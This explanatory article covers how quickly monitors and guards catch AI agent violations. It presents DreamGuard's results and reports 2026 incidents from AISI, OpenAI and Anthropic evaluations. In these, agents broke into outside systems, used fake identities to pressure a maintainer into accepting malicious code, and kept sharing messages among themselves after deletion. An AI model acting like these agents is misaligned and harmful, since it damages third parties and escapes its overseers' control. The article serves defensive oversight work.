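DreamGuard is meant to warn earlier without using a slow model. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, and only the last exposes the file.

Before each action, DreamGuard combines the proposed action and the agent's latest observation with a compact summary of the run so far. It predicts the state that would follow and gives two scores. One estimates whether the action is hazardous, and the other rises when the run resembles the lead-up to a hazard. If the first score is high enough, DreamGuard blocks the action. If the evidence has only built up over several steps, it puts the action on hold. The summary has a fixed size, so the check does not slow down as the task gets longer.

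To teach the second score, the researchers gave risk values to the three steps before each hazardous action in the training data. A step *k* steps before the hazard received the value

exp(−(*k* − 1) / 1.5),

which is 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.51 for the one before that and 0.26 for the third.

DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over many steps, and tested on held-out runs. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and interrupted 3.7% of the safe runs. If a step takes ten seconds, 3.6 steps is about 36 seconds, which is plenty of time for software to respond but not enough for most people.

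The SafetyDrift test was probably small. Its detection and false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones. Catching 26 of 27 unsafe runs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 84%, and one false alarm in 27 safe runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 16%.

DreamGuard gave much less warning on the three benchmarks it had not been trained on. On ASSE-Security, it stepped in early in 34.8% of unsafe runs. Its average lead was 0.33 steps on AgentDojo and 0.27 on ASB. An early stop comes at least one full step ahead, so these averages must count runs without an early stop as zero. At most 33% of unsafe runs on AgentDojo and 27% on ASB were therefore stopped early.

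These benchmarks mostly contain immediate hazards, such as an injected command, which an inline guard can still stop in time by blocking the hazardous action itself. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened at some point in 77.2% of unsafe runs. In over half of those, it first intervened either at the hazardous action, which is in time, or after it, which is too late. The results don't show how often each happened.

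DreamGuard also raised more false alarms on the unfamiliar benchmarks. It interrupted 9.8% of safe runs on ASSE-Security, 13.6% on ASB and 29.4% on AgentDojo.

An early-detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because any guard can step in early if it interrupts often enough. GuardAgent stepped in early in 87.1% of SafetyDrift's unsafe runs, but it also interrupted 66.7% of the safe ones. When the researchers skipped DreamGuard's first stage of training, its share of early stops on ASSE-Security rose from 34.8% to 63.0%, but it interrupted 92.0% of safe runs.

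The researchers also ran DreamGuard alongside a working GPT-5.1 agent with simulated tools. Of 48 unsafe cases, 9 ended safely without a guard and 35 with DreamGuard, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 49 to 47 of 52. With TS-Guard, the best competing guard, 32 unsafe cases ended safely and the number of harmless tasks completed fell by the same amount. Each run had at most six steps, so this experiment shows little about long tasks, and none of the attacks adapted to DreamGuard.

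### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

The institute, known as AISI, tests advanced AI models before and after their release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

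AISI made the test conditions unusually permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. The rate of 10 in 122 therefore doesn't apply to everyday AI products.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The earliest actions had gone undetected for up to three days before the alert, and responding twice as fast would have saved at most half an hour.

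AISI concludes that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. That seems likely, since three days leaves a lot of room for improvement. Such monitoring would have been hard, though, because the agents were supposed to be hacking, and the monitor would have had to distinguish the simulated target from everything else on the internet.

The maintainer's refusal did come in time, because a person had to approve the malicious code before it could enter the project, which in effect served as an inline check. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

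AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had introduced real-time monitoring, tightened internet access and reassessed how it designs its tests. It was then able to resume most of its evaluations, about two months after the incident.

### Discovery at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the same month, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full capabilities, according to its technical report. The dates below come from Fortune (2026), The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

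| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The agents' activity causes an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services, which OpenAI repairs |
| 9 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 | The attack ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown party's AI agent |
| 19 | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own systems and starts investigating |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, learns that Hugging Face has already done so, and realises that its own models were responsible |
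| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The agents gained control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, which took 11 days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own models.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the affected service and deleted messages that agents had been leaving for one another. This did not stop the agents, which were communicating again four days later.

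The amount of evidence was part of the difficulty. Fortune reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack, averaging two to three a minute, and that most failed. Failed attempts can reveal an attacker, but Hugging Face notes that agents also increase the volume of evidence defenders have to interpret. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* adds that AI safety guardrails hindered Hugging Face's investigation, so safeguards can also slow a defender's response.

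OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the tests lacked a monitor that the company already had. But a flag would have prevented the breach only if something had halted the agents within hours, and OpenAI responded to the earlier signs much more slowly.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) notes that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, and that the earliest dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), two of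 the three organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information.

That search missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that came to light only in August, while staff were preparing records for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

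A search months after a break-in is too late to prevent it, but can find victims who don't know it happened. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has since said it will expand its continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts.

Continuous monitoring may still detect a violation only after it has happened. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, describes a system that monitors an AI lab's internal coding agents. The system covers about 99.9% of their traffic, and a GPT-5.4 model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. If the office assistant leaked the salaries five minutes into an hour-long session, such a review could come as late as 85 minutes after the leak.

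### Ways to avoid being too late, and their costs

The most direct way to stop a violation in time is to block inline, checking each call before it runs. This delays the agent and interrupts its work, since even rare false alarms add up over a long task. The operator also has to decide whether calls should go ahead when the check fails, which leaves the agent unguarded, or wait, which stops all work.

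A company can instead delay the action so that a slower check has time to finish. If it held the assistant's outside emails for 15 minutes, the alert that took 12 minutes would come in time. The delay would also let a monitor examine the whole run before anything left the company.

But the delay has to be longer than the slowest response, not the average one. If one alert in ten waits an hour because the reviewer is in a meeting, the 15-minute delay fails for that alert, and at night it might fail for all of them. Holding every flagged email until a reviewer decides would prevent this, but a false alarm could leave a supplier without an answer until morning. Delays also add up when the agent needs a reply to each message before it can send the next, so holding twenty messages for 15 minutes each would add five hours to a task.

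For deletions and edits, an undo period lets the action happen at once and still gives people time to notice. The deleted data still takes up storage, and keeping it is a problem if the user wanted it gone, for example because the company had no right to keep a former employee's file. The agent must also be unable to erase the spare copy, or it could make the deletion permanent in one run. Even 48 hours may be too short if nobody looks for the deleted records until the end of the month.

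An undo period can't help with the salary list, so the company might require the manager to approve anything the assistant sends outside the company after opening the payroll file. This is an inline check with a person in place of the classifier, and the email waits until she responds. The main drawback is the demand on her attention. Forty requests a day at 30 seconds each would take her 20 minutes, and she will be tempted to spend only three seconds on each. The company can keep the number down by requiring approval only for steps that nobody can reverse, and by using labels that show which requests are unnecessary.

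Narrower permissions avoid the timing problem because they require no detection. If an assistant has no means of deleting a database, no monitor has to catch the deletion in time. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, under design. It lists runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight later, under operation.

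The drawback is that the agent can do less, and someone has to predict what it will need. AISI had given agents internet access during tests so they could download tools, and had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation.

A permission can also be broader than its owner believes. In the Anthropic incidents, the company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. A test before each run that tries a connection that should fail, like the one in guardscope, would probably have exposed the mistake. After discovering the open connection, Anthropic suspended every hacking evaluation that might reach the public internet, according to Xinhua. This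 reliably prevents a repeat, but it also stops those evaluations.

### What the published incidents leave out

When an inline check blocks a leak, the result is usually one line in a private log, which the company has little reason to publish. When detection comes too late, the company may have to notify victims and answer reporters' questions. Published incidents therefore overrepresent late detection. They show that detection can take days or months, but not how often monitors succeed. The AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic cases come from hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so their delays may not be typical of agents at ordinary companies.

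Near misses occasionally become public. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another organisation's evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data. That alone does not show that anyone detected them in time, because an attack can also fail when there is no weakness to exploit.

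Undiscovered incidents are also missing, and counting them would make detection look worse. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing, and Anthropic might not have searched its records that July if OpenAI had kept quiet.

A company can test how fast its own monitoring is instead of relying on published cases. It could have its AI office assistant email a list of invented salaries to an outside address that the company owns, then time how long the alert takes and how long someone takes to respond. It should run the drill at three in the morning as well as during office hours.
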